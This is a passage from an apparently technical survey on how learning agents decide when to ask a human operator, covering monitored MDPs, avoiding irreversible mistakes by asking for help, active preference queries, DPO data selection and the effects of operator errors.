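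*Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) shows how badly optimism can fail here. An agent starts near the left end of a corridor, which has a small coin at the left end and a large one at the right. It can see what a coin is worth only after pushing a button, which carries a penalty. The best policy is to collect the large coin without pushing the button, but the agent has to push it at least once to learn which coin is larger. An optimistic agent starts with high value estimates for both coins, so it takes the nearer one without pushing the button. Because it doesn't see the coin's value, its estimate stays high and it keeps collecting the small coin forever.

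Their solution is to separate exploring from earning. At each step t, the agent finds the combination of state and action it has tried least often. If N is the number of times it has tried that combination, it goes there by the quickest route it knows whenever

log t / N > threshold

Otherwise it takes the action that looks best. The logarithm grows slowly, so the agent explores less and less but never stops. With this rule the agent eventually finds an optimal policy, provided every reward is visible under some circumstances. The rule does not account for the value of what the agent will learn, so the agent gives the corridor in Krueger's forked world as much attention as the tips.

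An agent may be unable to observe some rewards, however much it explores. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Taylor and Bowling, 2025) presents an agent for this setting. The agent is optimistic about rewards it may still get to see, which gives it a reason to look for them, and assumes the worst about rewards that stay hidden after many attempts. It ends up with the policy that has the best guaranteed result, whatever the hidden rewards are. The paper also gives the first proven bound for this setting on how well the agent does after a limited amount of experience.

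Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, replaced small tables of states with neural networks, which can estimate a hidden reward from visible rewards in similar states. A robot that an operator has judged in two kitchens could then work in a third without supervision. The estimate may be wrong if the third kitchen differs in a way that matters, so they also make the agent cautious about uncertain rewards.

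### Mistakes that can't be undone

Trial and error can replace asking with little loss only if the agent survives its errors. Suppose a wrong action at R wrecks the robot, and the robot first reaches R on trip 20, when it already knows what to do at C. The remaining 80 trips would earn 4.3 each on average, so a wrong guess loses 344 in future earnings as well as the usual 10. The robot guesses wrong half the time, so the operator's answer is worth 177, compared with 5 if the robot could recover.

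In the worst case, an agent without help can't do well at all. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of two unfamiliar actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which from anything it has seen. Most theories of reinforcement learning avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake or that someone resets it periodically.

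Being able to ask an operator also helps, but is not sufficient. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) considers an agent that faces a situation at each of T steps. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance of survival is the product of these probabilities. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only from the operator's answers. The goal is for the agent to survive nearly as often as the operator would, while asking on a smaller fraction of steps as T grows.

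They prove that this is impossible in general, even with a perfectly safe operator. The proof divides the range of situations into many sections, each with its own safe action, so the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another. With a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, for example, at least 90% of the sections never get a question, and the agent can only guess there. If each wrong guess has a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent has only about a 1 in 77,000 chance of surviving the whole run.

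The positive result needs more structure. The operator's policy must come from a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. What the operator does in one situation must also be nearly as safe in similar ones. If μ(x, a) is the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in situation x, and π is the operator's policy, this means that

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · (distance between x and x′)

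for some constant L. The agent doesn't need to know L, but it does need to measure how far it is from situations it has asked about.

The algorithm uses a standard learner to predict the operator's action and asks a few questions at random to keep the learner accurate. Before acting on a prediction, it finds the nearest situation where the operator chose that same action when asked. If that situation is too far away, the agent asks. The learner keeps mistakes rare, and the distance test ensures that each mistake happens close to a situation where the action was right, so the mistake carries little risk. An agent that expects a longer run uses a stricter distance limit. As the run length T grows, both the fraction of steps with a question and the total extra risk compared with the operator approach 0.

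In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended this to MDPs in which actions have lasting consequences, the agent gets no resets, and the goal is high reward as well as safety. They compare the agent's total reward with what the operator would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent that has landed in "Hell" gets no credit for doing as well as possible there. If each step earns at most 1 and the agent's extra risk in the earlier problem, summed over the steps, is at most ρ, the agent loses at most (T + 1)ρ in reward, because departing from the operator's path can lose no more than all the reward that remains. Since ρ shrinks as T grows, the average loss per step goes to 0.

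Both the loss and the number of questions are of the order of

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

apart from a logarithmic factor in the loss and some constants, where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. With one dimension and a million steps, the formula gives about 32,000 questions, or 3% of steps. With ten dimensions it gives about 534,000, or 53%. A camera image has far more than ten dimensions, so for a realistic robot the bound allows it to ask nearly all the time. Plaut and colleagues suggest that initial recordings of the operator would help, because the agent could then skip questions about situations they cover. They also say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It takes a great deal of computation, and it needs a perfect measure of unfamiliarity, which doesn't exist. Danesh and colleagues' disappointing results with a novelty detector show how far off that may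 be.

This agent asks when a situation is new, without estimating what an answer would gain. It therefore asks about unfamiliar situations that are harmless, but it doesn't need a prior. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) instead describes a Bayesian agent that holds a very broad prior over possible environments and gives control to a trusted mentor when its remaining uncertainty makes its own plan look risky. The paper proves that the agent's average reward catches up with that of the best available mentor, and that the agent, when following its own plan, won't be the first to trigger any given event that has a simple enough description. For example, if no mentor has ever opened a certain valve, the agent won't open it on its own initiative. The agent is theoretical, and the paper leaves versions that a computer could run to future work.

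*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) lets the agent do nothing when there is nobody to ask. The agent follows its usual policy, and learns from the result, only when the situation is familiar enough to rule out a catastrophic error. When situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, its average loss per step still goes to 0.

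## Asking the operator to compare behaviours

Some operators can neither demonstrate a task nor score an agent's performance. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot arm with many joints, which few people can steer well. But most people can watch two videos of the arm and say which movement they prefer, and an agent can learn a reward function from a series of these comparisons.

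The operator's choice between two behaviours gives the agent at most 1 bit of information, so the agent may need many answers. The agent also has to choose which pairs to ask about, and 1,000 possible behaviours make 499,500 pairs.

### How the operator chooses

Most of these methods assume that the reward of a behaviour is a weighted sum of its features, such as its speed or its distance from obstacles. Write φ(A) for the features of behaviour A and w for the weights, so that R(A) = w · φ(A). The agent can measure the features but has to learn the weights. In the logistic model, an operator who compares A with B chooses A with probability

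P(A | w) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

This is the exponential model used earlier for action queries, applied to whole behaviours. If the two rewards are equal, the operator picks A half the time. The probability of picking A rises to 0.9 if A's reward is 2.2 higher than B's, and to 0.99 if it is 5 higher.

The operator's answer depends only on the difference between the two drives' features. If the drives differ only in speed, the answer is evidence about the weight on speed alone. Doubling every weight doesn't change which drive the operator prefers, so *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) limits the length of the weight vector w to 1.

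### Pairs on which likely policies disagree

The agent in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) shows the operator two short runs that begin in the same state. It keeps a posterior over policies instead of rewards. It assumes that the operator prefers the run closer to what they would have done, but makes more errors when the runs are alike.

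To find a pair of runs to compare, the agent draws a starting state, samples two policies from its posterior, simulates both from that state and measures how far the runs diverge. If they differ enough for the operator to choose reliably, it asks the operator which is better; otherwise it draws again. A slower rule generates many such pairs and picks the one for which the operator's answer should change the posterior most.

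In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to build up speed to escape a valley, the slower rule did as well with 50 queries as random selection did with more than 500. Many policies make the car behave in almost the same way, so the two behaviours in a random pair often looked alike. Active selection also helped a lot in balancing a pole on a cart. It helped little in swinging up a two-link robot, which the agent learned from about 25 random comparisons. It also helped little in balancing a bicycle, because the runs all began close to upright, where good and bad riding are easy to tell apart.

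Choosing pairs carefully therefore helps when informative pairs are rare. The tenfold saving may also overstate this benefit, because the random baseline always drew its policies from the prior, while the active rules drew theirs from the posterior, which provided better policies as learning progressed.

Disagreement between two policies doesn't measure how much the choice between them matters. Wilson and colleagues count differences in actions as well as in states, so two policies that take different actions in the robot's hall disagree, even though both actions lead to the same place.

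### Looking for a better behaviour

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, came closer to the expected-gain rule. Their agent shows the operator one new behaviour at a time and asks whether it is better than the best one so far. If x is the new behaviour and x* the best so far, the score is

EUS(x) = E_w[max(w · φ(x), w · φ(x*))]

Expected utility of selection (EUS) is the quantity that Viappiani and Boutilier used for sets of recommendations. The agent will keep whichever behaviour the operator prefers, so EUS is the expected value of the behaviour it keeps.

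Suppose x* is worth 5 and x is worth 10 or 0 with equal probability. The score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5. If the agent doesn't ask, it can expect 5 from either behaviour, so the question has an expected gain of 7.5 − 5 = 2.5. Subtracting the value the agent can expect without asking from the score always gives the expected gain if the operator makes no errors and the agent has only these two behaviours to choose from.

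Averaging over every weight vector w that fits the earlier answers takes too long when there are many features. APRIL therefore uses two representative weight vectors, one for each possible answer, and estimates the probability of each answer from how easily its vector fits the earlier answers. The approximation worked well in an artificial test, though random selection caught up as the number of dimensions rose from 10 to 100.

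Akrour and colleagues then tried APRIL on Mountain Car and on a simulated cancer treatment, where the agent sets a drug dose each month for a year to keep both the tumour and the side effects small. In both tasks, APRIL needed about 15 comparisons to match inverse reinforcement learning, which started from an expert's demonstration. They didn't test random pairs on these tasks, so the result shows that a few comparisons can be enough but not how much the query rule contributed.

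### Volume removal and the useless pair

Sadigh and colleagues' rule is called volume removal. When the agent updates its posterior after an answer, the candidates' probabilities add up to less than 1 before it rescales them. The missing part is the volume removed. The agent looks for the pair whose less effective answer removes the most, which Bıyık and Sadigh write as

max over pairs of min{E_w[1 − P(A | w)], E_w[1 − P(B | w)]}

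The agent constructs the two behaviours it asks the operator to compare, instead of picking them from a list. In a driving simulation, this method learned the reward faster than methods that chose pairs at random or only from a list.

However, the average of P(A | w) is the agent's probability that the operator will say A. The score therefore depends only on how unpredictable the answer is, like uncertainty sampling, and it has the same weakness.

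Suppose two reward functions are equally likely, and the operator prefers route A with probability 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other. The probability of answer A is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so either answer removes half the volume. Either answer also moves the odds between the two reward functions from 50:50 to 90:10, in favour of the one under which that answer was more likely.

Suppose the agent shows the operator two identical routes. The operator picks each with probability 0.5 under both reward functions, so either answer again removes half the volume. Volume removal therefore gives this pair the same score as the earlier pair, even though the answer removes the same share from both reward functions and leaves the odds at 50:50.

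If the reward functions are not equally likely, the useless pair can score highest. At odds of 60:40, the agent expects the answer A with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, so that answer removes only 0.42 of the volume, compared with 0.5 for either answer about identical routes.

| Odds | Routes shown | Volume removed by the less effective answer | Average volume removed | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
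| 50:50 | Different | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.53 bits |
| 50:50 | Identical | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 60:40 | Different | 0.42 | 0.487 | 0.51 bits |
| 60:40 | Identical | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) prove in *Asking Easy Questions* that, for any number of options K, a query can remove at most 1 − 1/K of the volume on average, and that K identical options reach this limit. They argue that volume removal has worked in practice because the search for the best pair usually gets stuck on a more informative pair before it finds a pair of identical options.

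### Information from a comparison

Bıyık and colleagues instead use information gain, which is the agent's current uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the reward. For the different routes at even odds, this is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, and for identical routes it is 1 − 1 = 0.

The subtraction favours questions whose answers the agent can't predict but the operator can give confidently. Suppose a household robot has to learn how fast to move, and the operator's preferred speed is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second. If the robot chooses questions only to split the possibilities in half, it may ask the operator to compare 4.9 with 5.1 metres per second, which few people could tell apart.

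In all four simulated tasks, tested with 100 random reward functions, learning was faster with information gain than with volume removal. Adding an "about equal" answer helped volume removal but didn't close the gap. Bıyık and colleagues then gave people 15 questions from each method in random order, with 15 participants for two simulated tasks and 12 for a real robot. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from those questions. Information gain had a smaller advantage in ease over random pairs, with simulated operators making only slightly fewer mistakes.

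Bıyık and colleagues also give the agent a stopping rule. If each question carries a penalty measured in bits, the agent should stop exactly when no question is expected to yield more information than its penalty. Planning several questions ahead can't change this decision, because on average earlier answers can't increase the information a later answer adds. Expected gain lacks this property. In the earlier example of the bridge and the gate, learning that the bridge is open makes the question about the gate worth more.

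The drawback of this convenience is that someone has to express the operator's effort in bits, and the value of a bit varies. In the example with different routes, a probability of 0.9 means that the better route is worth 2.2 more. If the robot must take one of the two, it loses 1.1 on average by guessing and 0.22 by following the operator's answer, so the question has an expected gain of 0.88. If the robot will take a third route that is best under both reward functions, the answer still provides 0.53 bits of information, but the question has an expected gain of 0.

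### Information Directed Reward Learning

In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) have the agent ask questions that help it choose between policies. They describe a robot that collects food for a person and can make only four moves. It doesn't know how much the person likes cherries, pears, apples or corn. The two routes that could plausibly be best both collect the cherry and skip the pear, so the robot only needs to ask about the apple and the corn.

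Their method, Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL), repeats three steps:

1. Draw several reward functions from the posterior and find the best policy for each.
2. Among these policies, find the two whose difference in total reward is most uncertain.
3. Ask the question that gives the most information about that difference.

If G(π) is the total discounted reward of policy π, the last step chooses the query q that maximises

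I(G(π₁) − G(π₂); answer to q | answers so far)

If two policies visit a state equally often, that state's reward does not affect the difference in their expected returns. When the agent's beliefs about rewards are Gaussian, the calculation is simple. The agent picks the two policies whose difference in return has the largest variance, then picks the question that would leave the least variance in that difference. It can ask the operator to compare or rate single states or longer behaviour.

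For the robot in the hall, the variance version makes the same choice as the expected-gain rule. The two policies with the most uncertain difference choose different actions at both junctions. Junction R adds 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 to that difference or subtracts it, which contributes 0.25 to the variance. Junction C adds or subtracts 3.8 and contributes 9.24, so the robot asks about C. If a mistake at R lost 1,000 instead of 10, R would contribute 2,500 and the robot would ask about R, as it would under the expected-gain rule. An agent that measured the uncertainty as entropy, without the Gaussian assumption, would ignore the size of these amounts and ask about R in both cases, as PAC-EIG does.

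Variance and expected gain can still rank questions differently. Suppose policy 1 beats policy 2 by 30 with probability 0.45, beats it by 10 with probability 0.45, and loses to it by 1 with probability 0.1. Asking whether the difference is 30 removes most of the variance, but the robot would choose policy 1 whatever the answer. Asking whether policy 1 loses removes much less variance, but has an expected gain of 0.1. IDRL selects the first question. But it would also ask about the bridge in the earlier example, because the answer reduces the uncertainty about the detour even though it can't yet change the plan.

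Lindner and colleagues tested IDRL with simulated operators. In two tasks, a robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, and the operator rated clips of its movement. The table shows the policy loss after 20 ratings.

| Query rule | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, policies updated for each query | 2.4 | 2.2 |
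| IDRL, policies found once at the start | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing questions by information gain about the reward did no better than choosing them at random, because it spread the questions over the whole corridor. IDRL started with clips near the starting position and moved on to others as the robot learned to move. Its estimate of the reward function was accurate where the policy needed it, though not necessarily more accurate overall. The better policies took more computing time, about 40 hours for the full version compared with 2 to 3 for the simpler rules.

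The results with comparison queries were less decisive. In a driving simulation, IDRL did only slightly better than choosing queries by information gain about the reward. Lindner and colleagues then used a neural network to learn eight simulated control tasks from 1,400 comparisons each. IDRL learned faster on average and was clearly better at making a one-legged robot hop, but it did worse than random selection in a few tasks, including the running cheetah. It could also choose from more clips, because it could show the behaviour of its candidate policies. Removing those clips lowered the average score but improved the result for the swimming robot.

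These tests did not include expected gain. The closest rule tested was expected policy divergence, which calculates how much the policy would change after a possible answer. It requires a new plan for every candidate question, so Lindner and colleagues couldn't run it in the large tasks. IDRL did better in small grids, partly because the biggest change to a policy isn't always the biggest improvement.

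IDRL also learns a reward function for one environment, so the robot that never asked about the pear would not know what to do in a kitchen where the best route passes a pear.

### Comparing actions during the task

IDRL assumes that the agent can practise easily and ask its questions before the result matters. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) considers a robot that is already at work. For example, a self-driving car may be behind a slower one, unable to move left, and unsure whether its passenger would rather slow down or overtake on the right. It can ask the passenger to compare these two actions.

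The agent prepares by training on many versions of the task, each with its own reward function. For each version ω, it learns Q(s, a; ω), the long-term value of action a in state s. During the drive it keeps a posterior over the versions and takes the action with the highest average value. To value a comparison query, it works out how each answer o would change the posterior and calculates

Σₒ P(o) · maxₐ E[Q(s, a; ω) | o] − maxₐ E[Q(s, a; ω)]

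The agent asks the query with the highest value if that value exceeds a threshold c. This is the expected-gain rule with an estimate of value that takes less computation, because the agent never has to find a new policy for the revised posterior. The agent must average before taking the maximum, because it has to pick one action without knowing ω. The formula in the paper takes the maximum first, which would give every question a value of 0, but the surrounding text describes the calculation above.

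The estimate overstates future rewards. Each Q(s, a; ω) is calculated by assuming that the agent will act perfectly for version ω after its next action, as though it were about to learn which version is true. In the hall, this gives the robot's trip a value of 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 4 = 4.3, but a robot that never asks earns only 3.29.

The estimate is also too pessimistic, because, like Expected Myopic Gain, it assumes that the agent will ask nothing more after the current question.

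Myers and colleagues argue that the two errors may offset each other, because an agent that is too confident about a later decision will usually find a question worth asking when it gets there. This happens in the hall example. Both actions in the hall have an average value of 4.3, and no answer about them changes that, so the robot moves on. At the junctions, a reliable answer is worth 5 at R and 0.8 at C. With a threshold of 0.5, the robot asks at whichever junction it reaches and earns the full 0.51 that it missed under the original rule.

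The optimism is harmful if the operator can't answer later. Suppose the robot can take a safe road worth 6 or a track that leads to a fork, where one branch is worth 10 and the other 0, and each is equally likely to be the better one. The method values the track at 10, so the robot takes it. If the operator answers at the fork and asking reduces the reward by 0.5, the robot earns 9.5. If nobody answers, it has to guess and earns 5 on average, less than the 6 from the safe road.

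In a study with 22 people, Myers and colleagues compared their rule with random questions and with a rule that asks when the value of the best action is uncertain. Each person supervised five simulated drives with each rule.

| Measure | Value of information | Uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked at important moments (rating out of 7) | 5.32 | 4.00 | 4.23 |
| Drove as the person wanted (rating out of 7) | 5.36 | 4.73 | 4.32 |
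| Difference from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
| Number of questions | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Repeated questions | 0 | 8.5 | 1.0 |

The new rule had the best average rating on every measure. It was rated significantly better than random questions on all of them, but significantly better than the uncertainty rule only on the timing of questions. Most of the uncertainty rule's questions repeated the previous one, because an answer doesn't necessarily reduce the uncertainty that triggered the question. In grid worlds with a simulated operator, the uncertainty rule did worse than random questions. The agent was unsure where the goal was, but this often made little difference to how much reward it could get.

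The study supports valuing questions by how they affect the next decision, but the method depends on a set of training tasks that covers what the operator might want. Myers and colleagues also assume that the operator answers immediately, which would not always hold for a real car in city traffic.

### Comparisons for training language models

Developers of language models use comparisons on a much larger scale. A person or another model reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), developers train the language model on these choices without first fitting a separate reward function. DPO uses the logistic model above, and takes the reward of response y to prompt x to be

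β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained gives to response y for prompt x, π_ref(y | x) is the probability under a fixed reference model, and β is a constant. In online DPO, the model keeps generating new responses as it learns, and a judge compares them.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested whether active selection improves online DPO. The active method picked prompts by their entropy, then filtered response pairs by the difference in their rewards. It gave little or no benefit over random selection with models of up to 7 billion parameters. The paper's explanation is that modern models have already learned a great deal before this training begins, and that the responses they generate include many useful pairs.

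This fits the pattern in Wilson and colleagues' experiments. If the best available pair gives 0.5 bits of information and a random one gives 0.4, perfect selection saves about a fifth of the comparisons. In Mountain Car, where most random pairs showed nearly the same behaviour, selection could save far more. But *Random Is Hard to Beat* covers only one active method, which calculates neither information gain nor expected gain. It also leaves open whether models with 70 billion parameters or more would gain even less from selection or learn differently.

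Other work does report gains from selection, but only among comparisons that people or models have already made. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) uses the DPO formula to calculate the gap between a model's implicit rewards for the two responses, and treats this gap as a sign of how difficult the comparison is. The selected subsets trained better reward models and better DPO models than subsets chosen by other methods. This can save a developer training time, but it doesn't reduce the attention needed from the judges, who have already compared the responses.

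The quality of the responses may matter more than which pair the operator is asked to compare. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found that DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the preferred response and much less on that of the rejected one. A model could be very uncertain which of two poor responses the operator will prefer, and still learn little worth imitating from the answer. A developer with a limited budget might therefore do better to generate stronger responses than to search for the most uncertain pairs.

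### Batches collected before deployment

An agent with one operator can wait for each answer before choosing the next question. When hundreds of people label comparisons at once, waiting would leave most of them idle, so developers send questions in batches.

Bıyık and Sadigh studied this trade-off for robots, where finding a single good pair can take so long that the operator has to wait. Choosing a batch of the b highest-scoring pairs is quick, but those pairs tend to be nearly identical. One of their methods starts with a larger set of high-scoring pairs, then repeatedly finds the two most similar pairs and discards the lower-scoring one until b remain. They prove that this method removes at least 1 − ε of the volume that the best one-at-a-time strategy would remove, provided it can ask b · ln(1/ε) times as many questions. For batches of ten, guaranteeing 90% of that volume (ε = 0.1) takes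 about 23 times as many questions. This is a worst-case guarantee, but it shows how much an agent can lose by choosing questions before hearing the answers to the others.

Batch collection also removes much of the reason to base the query rule on the agent's current state. Before deployment the agent has no current state, so a developer using Expected Myopic Gain would have to average the gain over the situations the agent is likely to meet. Asking also delays no action, so the developer doesn't have to choose between asking now and waiting until the agent reaches the state in question. The developer still has to decide which comparisons to collect and how many. But one comparison among thousands changes the final policy very little, and calculating its expected gain would mean retraining the model for each possible answer, which is hard to justify if random pairs do almost as well.

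However, a batch of earlier comparisons can't cover what only the present operator knows. Thousands of comparisons may train a car to predict what most passengers like, but not whether today's passenger would rather overtake. The car can still find that out with one question when it comes up behind a slower vehicle, and the value of the question depends on the car's state.

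## Operator costs, errors and limited attention

Suppose the robot's operator now names the wrong action at a junction 10% of the time. At junction C, the robot's favoured action is right with probability 0.8, and following the operator's answer raises this to 0.9. The answer therefore gains 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, which is less than the cost of 0.5, whereas a perfect operator's answer would gain 0.8. At R, an answer raises the chance of a right choice from 0.5 to 0.9 and gains 4 instead of 5. Under the expected-gain rule, the robot stops asking at C and keeps asking at R.

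In general, if the operator errs with probability e, an answer at a junction gains (1 − e − c)d, or nothing if that number is negative. As before, c is the probability that the robot's favoured action is right and d is the extra value of the right action. Asking pays only if

c < 1 − e − cost/d

At C, the cut-off drops from 0.875 to 0.775, just below the robot's confidence of 0.8. At R, it drops from 0.95 to 0.85.

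| Score on arrival | Perfect operator | Errs 10% of the time | Errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain at C | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Expected gain at R | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Information gain at C | 0.72 bits | 0.36 bits | 0.18 bits |
| Information gain at R | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Robot's confidence at C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Robot's confidence at R | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A robot with a fixed confidence threshold asks the same questions whoever the operator is, because its confidence before asking doesn't depend on the operator. With a threshold of 0.9, it still asks in the hall and at both junctions. The answers now gain 0.58 per trip and the questions cost 1, for a net loss of 0.42. A robot that asks only at R has a net gain of 0.175. Risk and novelty scores have the same limitation, since they describe how the robot would do alone.

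Information gain falls as the operator makes more errors, but at a 20% error rate an answer at C still provides 0.18 bits of information, although its expected gain is 0. A query rule trained by reinforcement learning adapts to the operator errors that occur during training, but it needs more training if the operator or the cost changes.

The robot could also ask a second time if the first answer at C contradicts its own choice. The other action is then right with probability 0.69, and a second answer would gain 0.83 before its cost, provided the operator's errors are independent. But a contradiction comes up on only 26% of visits, and the plan as a whole loses 0.014. At a cost of 0.48 per question the plan would gain 0.011, but a myopic robot would miss this gain, as it does with the bridge and the gate.

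### When the agent misjudges its operator

These calculations assume that the robot knows the operator's error rate. If it wrongly believes the operator is perfect, it asks at C and expects a net gain of 0.3 per visit. After the cost of the question, it actually loses 0.1 per visit if the true error rate is 10%, and 0.9 if the rate is 30%. At 30%, the robot replaces its own choice, which is right 80% of the time, with advice that is right only 70% of the time.

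The opposite mistake is harder to discover. A robot that wrongly believes its operator errs 20% of the time never asks at C, so it never gets answers there that could correct its belief.

The noisy-operator formula used earlier also treats errors as random, so they average out over several answers, but an operator with partial knowledge can make the same error every time. *Shared Control with Black Box Agents using Oracle Queries* (Avraham and Mirsky, 2024) tests this with a controller that shares a task with a second agent whose state it can't see. At each step both choose an action, and the step succeeds only if they agree. The controller can consult one of two simulated operators. The "teacher" knows the whole system and names the action that is best over the entire run. The "expert" knows only the second agent's side and names the action that is best for the next step alone.

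In a task called Strategy, the pair must accept one failed step to set up later successes. The table shows the share of failed steps.

| When the controller asks | Teacher | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 47% | 49% |
| Always, in training and testing | 1% | 99% |
| When the estimated information gain is high | 52% | 51% |
| When its confidence is below 0.95 | 53% | 49% |
| When a learned rule favours asking | 8% | 56% |

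An operator who was right about the next step but wrong about the task doubled the failure rate of a controller that always asked. Avraham and Mirsky conclude that all three query rules learned when not to rely on the expert. For the first two, the table shows only that they avoided harm. They did no better with the teacher, whose advice could have prevented nearly all the failures, so they did not distinguish good advice from bad. Only the rule trained by reinforcement learning made good use of the teacher, and its results varied widely between runs.

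The reward for that learned rule counted successes and failures but included no penalty for questions, so training gave no incentive to ask fewer. In a simulated moon landing, the agent using this rule asked 190 times in 200 steps. With the other two rules, it asked 18 to 20 times and had slightly lower failure rates.

### Operators who vary without being wrong

When one operator alternates between good options, or two operators prefer different ones, an agent that imitates them stays uncertain and keeps asking, as the robot does in the hall. *Active Imitation Learning from Multiple Non-Deterministic Teachers* (2020) separates the variation within each operator's choices from the variation between operators. More data reduces the agent's uncertainty about its own model, but not either kind of variation. Estimating that model uncertainty takes a lot of computation. In a small grid, the estimate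 only started to work properly with 50 samples per calculation.

The paper's alternative, Active Performance-Based Imitation Learning (APIL), bases the decision to ask on predicted progress. Whenever the agent asks, the operator names an action and reports the distance to the goal. After each run, the agent labels each state it passed through "continue" if the run ended close enough to the goal or if the distance at least halved between two later questions, and "ask" otherwise. It then trains a classifier on these labels to decide whether to ask in later runs.

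One test used a 5-by-5 grid in which every route reaches the goal, so the best policy is never to ask. APIL was the only method that learned this with all four kinds of simulated operator. In the other test, the agent followed written directions through photographed houses. When the operator switched from a consistent choice among good actions to a random one, the query rates of two uncertainty-based rules rose from 31% and 27% of steps to 39%. APIL's query rate rose from 28% to 30%, and its success rate stayed at about 35%, the same as when the agent asked at every step. A simpler rule that predicts the agent's error performed almost as well with the random operator. But with two operators who had different habits, its success rate was 31%, compared with 36% for APIL.

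Like ThriftyDAgger's risk estimate, predicted progress doesn't show whether an answer would help. A run that succeeded only because of the operator's answers also gets "continue" labels. The method needs someone who can report the distance to the goal.

Different operators may also be good at different parts of a task. Sekhari and colleagues extend their margin-based rule to an agent that consults several experts, none of whom is reliable everywhere. The agent tries to match what a suitable combination of their answers would achieve.

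### What replaces the posterior in language-model agents

A language-model agent rarely has a list of candidate MDPs over which to hold a posterior. Several recent methods keep the expected-gain calculation but replace the posterior with something simpler.

Dong and colleagues' agent assigns probabilities to what the user might want, simulates the user's replies to possible questions, and asks when the expected improvement outweighs the user's effort. In 20 Questions, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives. Its lead reached 1.36 points of utility when questions demanded a lot of effort from the user.

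Nguyen-Hien and colleagues do something similar. If b is the agent's belief about the user's intent and s is the state of the task, the value of question m is

VoI(s, b, m) = E[V_act(s′, b′)]

where s′ and b′ are the state and belief after the answer, and V_act is the value of then acting at once. The agent samples an intent from b, simulates the answer, updates its belief and picks the best of several actions that a language model proposes. It subtracts the cost of asking and compares the result with the value of acting now.

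Both methods are essentially expected-gain rules. The second also accounts for the user's chance to correct an action afterwards. If the operator could undo a mistake at C for a penalty of 1, the robot would lose 0.2 on average by guessing, less than the 0.5 it would lose by asking.

A single number can be enough when the decision is simple. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, simulated a robot arm that fails to pick up or place an object for a cause the researchers planted, such as a weak grip or a heavy object. Each cause has one matching repair. The robot can act on its own diagnosis or ask a person first. A correct repair costs 1, a wrong one costs 10 and then requires the correct one, and a question costs 3. The simulated person names the true cause 80% of the time, gives a vague reply 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. After a vague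 reply, the robot falls back on its own diagnosis. If that diagnosis is right with probability p, the expected costs are

acting: p + 11(1 − p) = 11 − 10p

asking: 3 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.15(11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p

At 40% accuracy, acting costs 7.0 and asking costs 5.4, so the robot should ask. At 80% accuracy, acting costs 3.0 and asking costs 4.8, so it should act. The break-even accuracy is p = 0.59. It rises to 0.82 if a question costs 1 and falls to 0.24 if a question costs 6. If a question costs 10, the robot should never ask.

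Before subtracting the cost of the question, an answer saves 8 − 8.5p, where p is the accuracy of the robot's own diagnosis. The saving is 4.6 at 40% accuracy and 1.2 at 80%. The question costs 3, so asking is worthwhile in the first case but not the second. This too is an expected-gain calculation, with p in place of the posterior. Pathak and Krishna measure p separately for each type of failure. Their formula assumes that the robot obeys every clear answer, so the saving turns negative when p is above 0.94. An agent that weighed the answer against its own diagnosis would ignore the answer above that point, and the saving would be 0.

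The robot may also be able to find the answer without asking its operator. A small classifier using data from the arm's force sensors identified the cause of a dropped object 99% of the time, but no image classifier exceeded 55%. Pathak and Krishna therefore tested a third option, in which the robot reads a text summary of its force data at a cost of 0.5. This was the best choice for four of the six vision-language models they tested once questions cost 6 or more.

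### CATWAY and the price of a question

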